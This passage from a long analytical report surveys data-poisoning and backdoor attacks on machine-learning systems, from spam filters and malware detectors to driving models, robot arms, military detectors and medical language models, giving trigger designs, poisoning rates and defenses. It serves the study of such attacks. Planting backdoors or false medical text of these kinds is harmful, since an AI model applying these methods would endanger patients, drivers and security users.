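Security companies rely on services to which anyone can submit a file, and refusing files from strangers would leave them short of training data. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, explain that a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labeled files. Harmless files are especially hard to collect, because legitimate software includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones, and the same code built with different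 tools.

### One retraining cycle

A malware detector typically goes through these steps each time its maker updates it:

| Step | What happens | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | People submit files to a shared platform such as VirusTotal, and antivirus products send in files from customers' computers | Which files arrive, both harmless and harmful |
| Labeling | The platform runs many antivirus programs on each file and records their verdicts | Not the programs, but which verdict a submitted file will get |
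| Selection | The company turns the verdicts into labels and may add a small set of files that its own staff have checked | Very little |
| Conversion | Software turns each file into a list of numbers, its features | The content that the numbers describe |
| Training and testing | The company trains a new model and tests it on files held back from training | Not the training itself, but some test files may also be poisoned |
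| Release | Customers receive the new model | Which files the model then has to judge |

The rule for turning antivirus verdicts into labels varies. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) labeled an app harmless if no antivirus program flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and discarded apps flagged by one to three. In EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs, a file counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus programs flagged it.

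An outsider cannot change the labels that antivirus programs assign to submitted files, but rarely needs to. Clean-label poisoning works with correct labels, whether the attacker submits a harmless program that is labeled "safe" or a virus that is labeled "malicious".

Malware detectors are less exposed to the poisoned base networks that threaten face recognition. Severi and colleagues describe security companies as risk-averse and say these companies prefer to control their own training. Yang and colleagues say that antivirus companies seldom build on public models.

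### Early attacks on spam filters and worm detectors

Many spam filters of the early 2000s were Bayesian. They estimated from past mail how strongly each word suggested spam, then combined the estimates for a whole message. Much of what people called "Bayesian poisoning" in 2004 was evasion, in which spammers padded a message with innocent words to get that one message through, but this often failed. John Graham-Cumming told a spam conference at MIT that random words had got only 0.04% of his altered messages past one filter.

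Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, came closer to real poisoning in the same year. They added common English words to the spam in both a filter's training data and its test data. The share of blocked messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, so the filter was blocking more legitimate mail.

In 2006 two teams attacked programs that wrote rules for blocking computer worms. Chung and Mok targeted Autograph, which derived its rules from the traffic of suspicious computers. They made their computer look suspicious and then sent ordinary-looking traffic from it, so Autograph wrote rules that blocked ordinary traffic. Newsome, Karp and Song targeted a similar program, Polygraph, with worms that contained irrelevant patterns. Polygraph came to rely on those patterns, so later copies of the worm without them got through. Severi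 and colleagues see this as a forerunner of clean-label poisoning because the attackers did not need to control the labels.

The best-known early attack is described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008), which disabled SpamBayes, a Bayesian filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The paper assumes an organisation that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it receives. The attacker can send mail to the organisation, but that mail is always labelled as spam in training. The attacker can therefore train the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, but not to treat spam as harmless.

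SpamBayes first gives each word $w$ a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

$$P(w) = \frac{N_H\,S_w}{N_H\,S_w + N_S\,H_w}.$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and $S_w$ and $H_w$ are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, and the word "geologist" appears in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages. Its score is 0.09. If an attacker sends 100 messages that contain it, the score rises to 0.83. A more common word, in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23. The attack therefore most affects fairly rare words that appear mainly in legitimate messages, and most legitimate messages contain a few of them.

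Nelson and colleagues put tens of thousands of words into each attack message, so they did not need to know which words their victim used. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. 101 attack messages, each containing 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would be better off without it.

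The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that owners are more likely to notice the number of messages than their length.

They also tried to block one particular email, as a contractor might to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The attacker sends the customer spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the rival's name and products. After 300 such messages, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in an email changed how the filter classified 12 of 20 target emails. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) applies a similar idea to online elections, where the attacker makes a voter's spam filter silently hide messages sent by the voting system.

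Nelson and colleagues tested two defenses. One trained a small filter with and without each new message and rejected any message that caused too many mistakes. It caught every message filled with dictionary words and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it could not recognise messages aimed at a single email, because that email had not arrived yet. The other adjusted the scores at which the filter labelled a message as spam. This stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but the filter then marked almost all real spam as "unsure".

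### Poisoning a neural spam filter

SpamBayes is not a neural network, but similar attacks can work on one. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how researchers at the security company Kaspersky poisoned a copy of the training data for DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious email for a second check. They wanted the network to hold back all mail from one chosen company.

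DeepQuarantine processes only the technical headers of a message, while its labels come from the rest of the anti-spam system, which also analyzes the content. An attacker can therefore put obvious spam in messages with headers like the victim's. The system correctly labels these messages as spam, and the network learns to associate such headers with spam.

In the simplest version of the attack, poison had to make up about 5% of the training data. For a model trained on 100 million emails, that would be 5 million fake ones, which the researchers think Kaspersky's monitoring would probably notice. They then added a trigger, a date in the headers that matched the day of the new model's release. This version needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 emails. The standard measures of accuracy didn't change noticeably in either case, even though the test data contained the same share of poison as the training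 data.

The researchers detected both attacks by comparing how the old and new models scored legitimate mail. Ordinary retraining changed the scores very little, but poison produced a small cluster of legitimate messages with high spam scores. The comparison did not detect the poison when the date in it was a year away. This is a serious gap, although the experiment did not show that the poison would still work a year later.

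### Harmless files that carry a trigger

Severi and colleagues tested the clean-label attack described earlier, in which the attacker submits harmless programs that carry a trigger and later adds the trigger to a virus. Their trigger is a particular combination of feature values, which can include simple properties of a file's structure.

To choose the combination, they used SHAP, which estimates how strongly each feature pushes a detector toward "safe" or "malicious". One version of the attack looks for values that the detector doesn't strongly associate with either label, since a few poisoned files can change how it classifies them. Another copies combinations that already occur in many harmless programs, which is less effective but makes the poisoned files harder to tell apart from the rest.

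Severi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on EMBER, a dataset with 600,000 training files, half of them harmless. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker must add 6,000 files. They attacked a neural network and a detector built from decision trees, and tested other simple detectors on PDF documents and Android apps.

| Detector | What the attacker can change | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
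|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, Windows programs | Any features (8 used) | 1% | Over 97% |
| Neural network, Windows programs | Any features (32 used) | 1% | 95% |
| Decision trees, Windows programs, design unknown to the attacker | 17 features | 1% | 55% |
| Random forest, PDF documents | 30 features | 1.5% | 79% |
| Linear classifier, Android apps | 30 features | 2% | 57% |

The first two rows describe an attacker who can change any feature value, which nobody can do with a real file. EMBER describes each program with 2,351 features, and Severi and colleagues could reliably control only 17 of them without breaking programs or creating conflicts. In a test on real files, the harmless programs all kept their label, but only 61 to 66% of the altered viruses still worked. An attacker can discard the broken ones, so these failures make the attack more work but don't prevent it.

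The defenses made attackers choose between an effective attack and one that was hard to detect. In one set of runs with the 17 features, the most effective attack fooled the neural network 59% of the time. After a program that looks for unusual data points removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 14,500 harmless ones, the network again caught nearly every virus with the trigger. When the attacker copied common combinations, the same program found only 175 of the 6,000 poisoned files, but the attack fooled the network just 15% of the time. That rate might be enough for an attacker who sends out thousands of viruses, but not for one who needs a particular virus to get through.

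Commercial detectors train on far larger collections, and poisoning 1% of 100 million files would take a million poisoned files. As described earlier, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share in many attacks on language models. Severi and colleagues varied the share but not the size of the EMBER training set, so their results don't show whether this also holds for malware detectors.

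### A backdoor for one criminal's malware

Severi's backdoor protects any virus that carries the trigger, including those of rival criminals. Yang and colleagues realised that an attacker has little reason to protect rivals, and that a narrower backdoor might be harder to find. Their attack, called Jigsaw Puzzle, uses the fact that programs by the same author tend to resemble each other. It searches for a trigger that works only in combination with these similarities, and then hides it in harmless apps.

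The attack was tested on a small neural network detector, using 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 apps, was enough for the attack to work. Across ten families that an attacker might want to protect, the detector missed between 74% and 98% of the malware carrying the trigger, counting only malware that a clean detector would have caught. When malware from other families carried the same trigger, the detector missed between 9% and 66% of it. This rate was highest when the protected family closely resembled other families, because the trigger then worked for them too. Accuracy on ordinary apps hardly changed.

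These figures come from editing the feature lists directly. Yang and colleagues then built the triggers from pieces of code taken from harmless apps, which they could insert into real apps. For the three families they tested, the attack still worked 79%, 92% and 93% of the time. Collecting the code took 144 hours of computing, but an attacker would need to do this only once.

The narrower backdoor was harder to detect. Yang and colleagues tried four defenses, and the best was MNTD, which trains thousands of clean and backdoored models and another model to tell them apart. Its score is roughly the chance that it ranks a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.92 against Severi's attack and 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor in the Android detector, but never more than 0.57 against Jigsaw Puzzle. Two of the other defenses were also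 ineffective against Jigsaw Puzzle, and the fourth, which had been moderately good at spotting an ordinary trigger, did worse than guessing.

A defender could check for a backdoor in each malware family separately, but the attacker could respond by splitting one family into several. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that detectors should rely less on features peculiar to one family, which would leave fewer such features for the trigger to depend on.

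The experiment leaves out the constant change that makes these detectors need retraining. Yang and colleagues split their apps randomly between training and testing, so the malware in both sets came from the same period. They did show that the attack still works if the defender already has older samples of the protected family. With two-thirds of a family correctly labeled in the training set, the backdoor worked at least 88% of the time. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive several updates on new apps. Repeated updates often removed the backdoors from the image classifiers described earlier.

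### Intrusion detection

An intrusion detector monitors a network and raises an alarm when traffic looks unusual. It often learns what is normal from the network's own traffic, so an intruder's traffic can become part of its training data. Severi and colleagues cite Kloft and Laskov, who calculated limits on how far an attacker can shift a simple detector that represents normal traffic by an average and flags anything too far from it.

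A simplified calculation shows why the speed of learning matters. Suppose that the detector has averaged $m$ past connections and accepts anything within a distance $r$ of the average. The attacker keeps sending traffic that lies just inside this limit, always in the same direction. Each connection moves the average, as each accepted picture did in the phone's face template, but later ones move it less. After $n$ connections it has moved by

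$$r\left(\frac{1}{m+1} + \frac{1}{m+2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{m+n}\right) \approx r \ln\frac{m+n}{m}.$$

If $m$ is 10,000, moving the average by $3r$ takes about 190,000 connections. If the detector instead gives every new connection a fixed weight of 1/10,000, so that old traffic gradually loses its influence, each connection moves the average by $r/10{,}000$, and 30,000 are enough. Honest traffic would pull the average back in both cases, so a real attacker would need more. A detector has to reduce the influence of old traffic to keep up with a changing network, but this makes it easier to poison.

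Researchers have proposed defenses for these detectors too. Cretu and colleagues trained many small models, each on a small part of the traffic, and had them vote on which data to remove. Rubinstein and colleagues used statistical methods that a small amount of extreme data cannot shift far. All of this work concerns detectors much simpler than deep networks, so it provides little evidence of how much poison a neural intrusion detector could withstand. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found the same basic weakness in filters that companies retrain on attempts to misuse language models.

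### What happened at Gmail and VirusTotal

Gmail's spam filter is exposed to label-changing poisoning because users do some of the labeling. In *Attacks against machine learning*, which discusses Google's own defenses, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

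Bursztein's account is first-hand, so the attempts are well established, but he does not say whether any worked. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, comparing each new model with the previous one, and refusing to release a model that fails on a fixed set of known messages. The limit on contributions makes the attack harder because spammers need more accounts.

The evidence of an attack on a model is weaker in the VirusTotal case. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, reproduces the case from a collection of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of similar files from one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had turned one original file into many variants with a program that rewrites code, then uploaded them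 to VirusTotal. Many could not run, yet several antivirus companies classified them as ransomware.

This shows that someone submitted manipulated files and that antivirus companies labeled them as real ransomware. MITRE classifies the case as poisoning but does not identify who was responsible or any model that got worse as a result. The motive is also unclear. An attacker might waste antivirus companies' time or cause false alarms by teaching detectors that broken files are ransomware, but someone testing a code-rewriting tool could have left the same traces.

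An older dispute concerns the verdicts that companies use as labels. In 2015, two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had tricked rivals into flagging harmless files. Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* quotes their account that staff doctored a harmless file and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal so that rivals who flagged it might also flag the original. Kaspersky's chief executive called the story false. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, Kaspersky said that in November 2012 someone had manipulated it into flagging files from the Steam gaming platform and two internet companies.

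The accusation against Kaspersky remains unproven, but there is better evidence that someone was manipulating verdicts. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* notes that Microsoft and AVG, among others, had already reported a campaign to create false alarms, without naming a culprit. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that his company and Kaspersky had both experimented with ways to expose firms that blindly accepted their rivals' verdicts. If antivirus companies copy each other, four votes against a file may all come from one mistake. A false verdict poisons a model only if the model is trained on it, which can happen when training pipelines take their labels from these votes.

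### Cheaper ways past a detector

A criminal with easy access to the training data may still have better options than poisoning it. Bursztein describes underground services that test malware against every antivirus product, and others that disguise it automatically and offer a warranty. Because criminals can buy these services, a backdoor is worth the initial work only for a group with many viruses to hide, like the gang in the earlier calculation.

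Gmail, like Facebook, combines deep learning with other checks, including a simpler classifier and a system that tracks senders' reputations. Malware classifiers work alongside hand-written rules, and analysts may inspect the difficult cases. A backdoor in one model doesn't disable the other checks, unless developers trained them on the same poisoned files.

False reporting takes spammers much less money and effort than building a careful backdoor. They already need email accounts for their ordinary business, and Bursztein describes busy black markets where criminals buy them in bulk. Pressing "not spam" requires no knowledge of the model and can be repeated after every update, so the attack may be worth trying again even if it seldom works.

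## How exposed are self-driving vehicles and military systems?

Carmakers and armed forces don't give outsiders a simple way to affect their training data, whereas spammers can affect Gmail's by pressing a button in their own accounts. Most experiments on self-driving vehicles and military systems assume the attacker already has access to the data or the model.

### The stop sign and the sticky note

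In the standard example of a poisoned driving system, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs to train a network that finds signs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To plant a backdoor, they pasted an image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs in the training pictures and labeled those signs as speed limits. The poisoned networks then classified 90 to 94% of stop signs with these images as speed limits.

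Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87 to 90%, compared with 90% for an honestly trained network. But when the bomb was the trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, a drop a careful customer might notice.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used one photograph of one sign and did not involve a car.

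The attacker in *BadNets* is the company that trains the network for a customer, or someone who publishes a trained network. This attacker can poison as many pictures as they like, change the training settings and write the parameters by hand. An outsider who adds a few pictures to a carmaker's training data can do none of this, so the high success rates mainly show what a dishonest supplier could achieve.

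Gu and colleagues then tested whether a backdoor survives when a customer adapts the network to another country's signs. They kept the layers that compute features and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs.

| Network adapted to Swedish signs | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored and strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

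The trigger reduced the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the backdoored network's by 13.3, so part of the backdoor survived. For the last row, the researchers found the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20 before the Swedish training. An attacker who can only add pictures could not tamper with the weights this way. The researchers also counted any misreading as a success, so the test does not show that the attacker could still choose which sign the network would report.

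### Two traffic cones

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assumed a weaker attacker, who can add a few pictures to the training set but does not control the training or know the network's design. They attacked lane detection, which finds the edges of the lane in a camera picture. Their trigger was two traffic cones close together in the next lane, one upright and one on its side. Cones are common, but the researchers did not find this arrangement in the usual traffic datasets.

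In the simpler version, the attacker adds the cones to a picture and redraws the lane so that it bends the wrong way. The researchers measured the damage as the angle between the direction $u$ from the car to the true end of the lane and the direction $v$ to the end that the network predicts:

$$\alpha = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Networks trained without poisoned pictures were off by about 1 to 3 degrees on pictures with the cones. With 20 poisoned pictures in a training set of 3,626, networks of four different designs were off by 16 to 25 degrees on average. Increasing the number of poisoned pictures to 100 made little difference. A car that travels 10 meters at 23 degrees off course ends up about 4 meters to the side, roughly one lane over. On pictures without the cones, the poisoned networks were about as accurate as the unpoisoned ones.

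A person checking the pictures could spot a lane drawn in the wrong place, so the researchers also developed a version of the attack with correct labels. Training programs shrink pictures before training, and some methods of shrinking use only a few of the original pixels. By changing those pixels, an attacker can make a picture that shows a right-hand bend at full size and a left-hand bend with cones after shrinking. The label looks correct to a reviewer, but the network learns that a left-hand bend with cones goes right. This version shifted the predicted direction by 21 to 35 degrees. The attacker has to know how the developer shrinks pictures, or add poison for each common method.

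Han, Yang and colleagues then tried both versions on real roads, using a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a small unmanned vehicle. In one test, the small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into roadside trees. The team published pictures and videos of these tests but no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the attack works outside a dataset.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* that earlier attacks of this kind have limited effect when the viewpoint, weather or light changes. They used mud as the trigger, in spots of any shape on the road or the camera lens, and it worked considerably better. But mud is probably too common to be a good trigger.

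Evasion, which doesn't involve tampering with training data, may also be a better choice for an attacker. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car driving in front of the victim, and changed the pattern on the screen as the victim reacted. In a simulator, they led the victim to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 routes. The attacker has to stay in front of the victim, and needs the victim's driving model or a similar one to design the patterns. Still, the result weakens the case made earlier by Han, Yang and colleagues, who argued that evasion is impractical on roads because the patterns look strange and may work in one place but fail in another.

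### Driving models that predict and follow instructions

Some newer driving systems include a language model that answers questions about the road and helps plan the route. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of one such model, DriveVLM. Their trigger combines graffiti on a wall with an instruction translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. Across poisoning rates of 2.5, 5 and 10%, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on the smaller version of the model and 90% on the larger one, and the backdoor almost never activated without the trigger. These rates are for the model's responses, not a car's movements. On the road, someone would also have to give the car an instruction in the trigger language near the graffiti.

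Other triggers need no special instruction. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections as triggers. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the path that the attacker's own cars take around the victim, and tests the attack in simulation.

Another kind of driving system predicts the next moments of video and plans a path from the prediction. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, poisoned an open-source system of this kind with eight-frame clips. They inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so the model learned that such riders vanish. With 5% of the clips poisoned, or about 1,400, the system erased the rider from its prediction in 92.5% of tests. In 86.2% of tests, it both erased the rider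 and planned to drive on when it should have slowed down or stopped.

Checking labels could not have caught this poison, because the "label" of each clip is the genuine video that follows. However, the researchers measured planned paths and did not drive a car. The trigger would also appear too often in a city where many delivery riders wear yellow helmets.

Researchers have tested similar attacks on real robot arms, whose models turn camera pictures and written instructions into movements:

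- *AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that made an arm carry out a chosen sequence, such as putting fried chicken in the rubbish, in 50% of real trials. The arm's performance on clean tasks was only 60%, and both figures were lower than in simulation.
- In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a few poisoned demonstrations taught an arm that normally picks up Lego bricks to move to one fixed position whenever the instruction contained a trigger word.
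- The trigger in *State Backdoor* (2026) is the arm's starting position, which a technician could set during ordinary maintenance.
- *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports control over an arm's whole movement with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, including in trials on a real robot.

These results make it more plausible that behaviour planted in a dataset can carry over to a moving machine. But a robot arm on a bench has fewer safeguards than a car, and the 50% success rate would be too low for many attackers.

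### Carmakers' own data and backup sensors

A carmaker that films its own roads is still partly exposed to poisoning because, as Han, Yang and colleagues point out, developers commonly pay outside companies to annotate their pictures. Like the hired labeler in the file filter example, a dishonest annotator would need an accomplice, who would put real cones in front of the carmaker's cameras. The trick with shrunken pictures requires someone who can alter the files, such as a data vendor. Shuai and colleagues add that developers often base predictive driving models on outside recordings or published models, which would expose them to a dishonest supplier like the one in *BadNets*.

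Large training sets may protect carmakers better than secrecy. Han, Yang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned pictures but not the number of clean ones, so their results don't show whether 20 poisoned pictures would be enough in a collection of millions.

The other objection is that a car's remaining sensors and control rules can overrule one bad reading. How well this works depends on the error. A laser scanner measures distances, so it could still detect the rider that the poisoned model missed. It would help less with a misread stop sign, though a stored map of stop signs could correct that mistake. A limit on sudden steering might prevent a swerve into the trees, but it would not make a car stop at a junction.

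A backup also has to be independent of the poisoned model. In *BadDreamer*, the path planner had trained only on clean data, but it still planned to keep driving because it got its information about the road from the poisoned part of the system. Systems that turn camera images directly into a path have fewer places where engineers can add a separate check. None of these driving experiments tested a production car with all its sensors and rules, so their results can't be used to estimate how often poisoning would cause a crash.

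### What the TrojAI program found

The most substantial official evidence on military and intelligence systems comes from TrojAI, a program on backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2019. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program concentrated on finished models because organisations often get these from suppliers and cannot inspect the training data. Testers built clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart. The models included image classifiers, language models and detectors of malicious PDF files.

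The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably the most successful method in the program, but it takes much more computing. Both methods raised false alarms on clean models, because these also learn shortcuts. For example, a classifier whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow.

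Detection also depended on how reliably the backdoor worked. In one round on language models, the four best detectors separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An earlier round on question answering found only a small drop in detection accuracy. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but an attacker who can accept some failures might choose a weaker backdoor to avoid detection.

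Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain the model is clean. They ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is mildly reassuring, but the detectors struggle with large models, and the program did not cover most models over seven billion parameters.

The report also warns of power cuts and deaths on the battlefield. TrojAI did not measure either risk, and it mostly did not address how poison would get into military data. Reese and colleagues say other programs at IARPA and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, will take up the work, but do not name the programs.

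### Commercial models and enemy tanks

Armed forces that use commercial language models depend on training data they did not choose. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon is adopting such models through a platform called GenAI.mil and that they are trained partly on public information. The article advertises a defense conference in February 2027, so it is weak evidence of how serious the danger is. It also overstates the results of the 250-document experiment described earlier, claiming that attackers need only post the documents online and that the backdoor works in a language model of any size.

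The argument about public data does not depend on that claim. A buyer cannot check the training text of a finished model, and TrojAI's methods are least effective on the largest models. If the public and military versions of a commercial model share the same pretraining, a foreign state could also try the trigger on the public version to find out whether the poison worked. The attacker would still need to get the trigger into something the military version reads, and further training for military use might weaken the backdoor.

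Military target-recognition systems are harder to reach through the web, but an enemy may still be able to influence their training data. ExecutiveGov cites an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles look in the training images. Suppose that an army paints an unusual marking on its supply trucks for years while foreign satellites photograph them. Analysts correctly label the pictures as trucks, and a network trained on them may learn to associate the marking with trucks. If the army then paints the marking on its tanks in a war, the network may mistake them for trucks. As in the clean-label attack on malware detectors, the training labels are all correct. The scenario is hypothetical, and the marking might be too small to see or too rare in the pictures to have any effect.

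### How exposed vehicles and armed forces are

Few people would profit from making a car misread a sign. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can take it down, which also works on human drivers. The attackers with the most to gain are those who want to harm or divert a particular passenger, or to stop a whole fleet at once. Causing an error in a military system is worth far more to an attacker, since a state might pay a great deal to hide its tanks or disable an enemy's drones.

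Outsiders gain access to a carmaker's data mainly as annotators, vendors or model suppliers. Military image collections are probably better guarded, although the enemy can still choose what it shows the camera. Commercial language models are the most exposed, because anyone can publish text that their developers may collect.

Retraining helps attackers less with self-driving vehicles and military systems than with spam filters, because the carmaker or army decides when to retrain and an outsider may never learn the date. Developers of commercial language models often release new versions, which could remove an old backdoor, but a poisoned web page can stay online and enter the next training set too.

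Full autonomy removes the human checks that can catch a system's mistakes. A driverless taxi has nobody watching the road who can brake when the car does not, and when a drone chooses its own targets, no analyst compares them with other intelligence first.

Self-driving vehicles therefore seem less exposed than spam filters and malware detectors, even though their errors can be dangerous. Military systems are more likely targets because their adversaries have a strong motive and the means to recruit insiders or corrupt suppliers. Attackers can most easily reach the training data of the commercial language models that militaries adopt, and backdoors in those models are the hardest to detect.

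## How exposed are medicine and finance?

Commercial language models also answer medical questions, and anyone who gets false text into their training data may be able to make those answers dangerous. Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University tested this in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They worked with The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use to train language models. According to a website summary of the study by AMPLYFI, a market-intelligence company, 27.4% of the medical concepts in the collection appear in parts that nobody vets.

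### False medical text

Alber and colleagues used AI to write false medical articles, added them to a training dataset and trained models on it. According to TechSpot, the articles covered three fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery. One fabricated study concerned the safety of opening a patient's skull without anesthesia. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, explains that an attacker could hide such articles in a web page's code, where a program gathering training data would find them but visitors would not.

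The false text made up as little as 0.001% of the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a resulting 4.8% increase in harmful answers. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, says over 7% of answers were harmful. The two figures are hard to compare because the first could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, and the second includes any harmful answers the model would have given without the poison.

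Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, would take 40,000 articles. This works out at

$$\frac{0.00001 \times 2{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}{40{,}000} = 500 \text{ tokens per article}.$$

Generating the 40,000 articles would cost less than $100, but the attacker would still have to get them past a developer's filters. Most of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted in stored web pages failed at that stage. NYU Langone's page gives the impression that the team poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 themselves. The passage that Kowatek quotes gives only a cost estimate for LLaMA 2, so it is not evidence that the harm was measured in either model.

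This attack differs from a backdoor because it needs no trigger. A patient who asks an ordinary question can get the false answer, and the attacker never has to touch the model while it is in use. The disadvantage is that the poison has to compete with all the accurate text on the same subject. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model repeats a false claim about as often as its training text does. If $m$ poisoned articles make the claim and $c$ honest ones contradict it, the chance of a false answer is

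$$\frac{m}{m+c}.$$

For false articles to make up 20% of the articles on a medical subject, an attacker needs 40,000 of them if there are 160,000 honest ones. For a rare disease with 1,000 honest articles, 250 are enough, so obscure subjects are probably the easiest to poison with false claims. A backdoor doesn't have to compete with honest articles, which helps explain why 250 documents could plant one in models of very different sizes.

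The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data. This is probably because the benchmarks cover many subjects and the poison changes the answers on only a few.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* points out that experts cannot realistically screen this much training text. Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking the model's answers instead. Their program compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

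The second figure would fall in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. If half the answers in the test were harmful, for example, the program must have wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. In a hospital where 1% of answers are harmful, it would then raise roughly 23 false alarms for every correct one, and staff would probably start to ignore it.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes hidden instructions in a web page or clinical note as often a more pressing danger than poisoning for medical tools that look up documents while in use. An attacker who uses such instructions doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model.

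### Scans and patient records

Hospitals also use models that read scans and patient records, and researchers have planted ordinary backdoors in such models. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes one in a classifier trained on PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection of small chest X-ray images. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time on average over five runs.

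At every poisoning rate, a detector that combined two known methods had at least a 99.6% chance of ranking a poisoned X-ray as more suspicious than a clean one. But the same detector did poorly on the CIFAR-10 photographs when 10% of the images were poisoned and the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Its success on one set of X-rays is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on other scans.

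*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses gaps in patient records as the trigger. Intensive care staff are too busy to record every measurement, so on average more than half the cells in such records are empty. The models used 17 measurements over the first 48 hours, a grid of 816 cells per patient, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The attacker empties some cells and fills others to produce a particular pattern. To make the pattern look natural, Joe and colleagues generated it with a neural network trained on the gaps in ordinary records.

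With 0.4% of the training records poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on the simplest of four models. An earlier method had needed 3%. The models were also scored from 0 to 1 on a standard measure of how well they identify the patients who die. At a poisoning rate of 2%, that score fell by up to 0.45 on records with the trigger, but by only about 0.01 on ordinary records.

A false prediction of survival could delay a patient's treatment. However, the attacker has to edit that patient's record to insert the trigger, and someone who can do this could also enter a false blood pressure. The backdoor's main advantage is that its trigger, a missing value, attracts less attention than a wrong value would.

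### Hospitals that share a model

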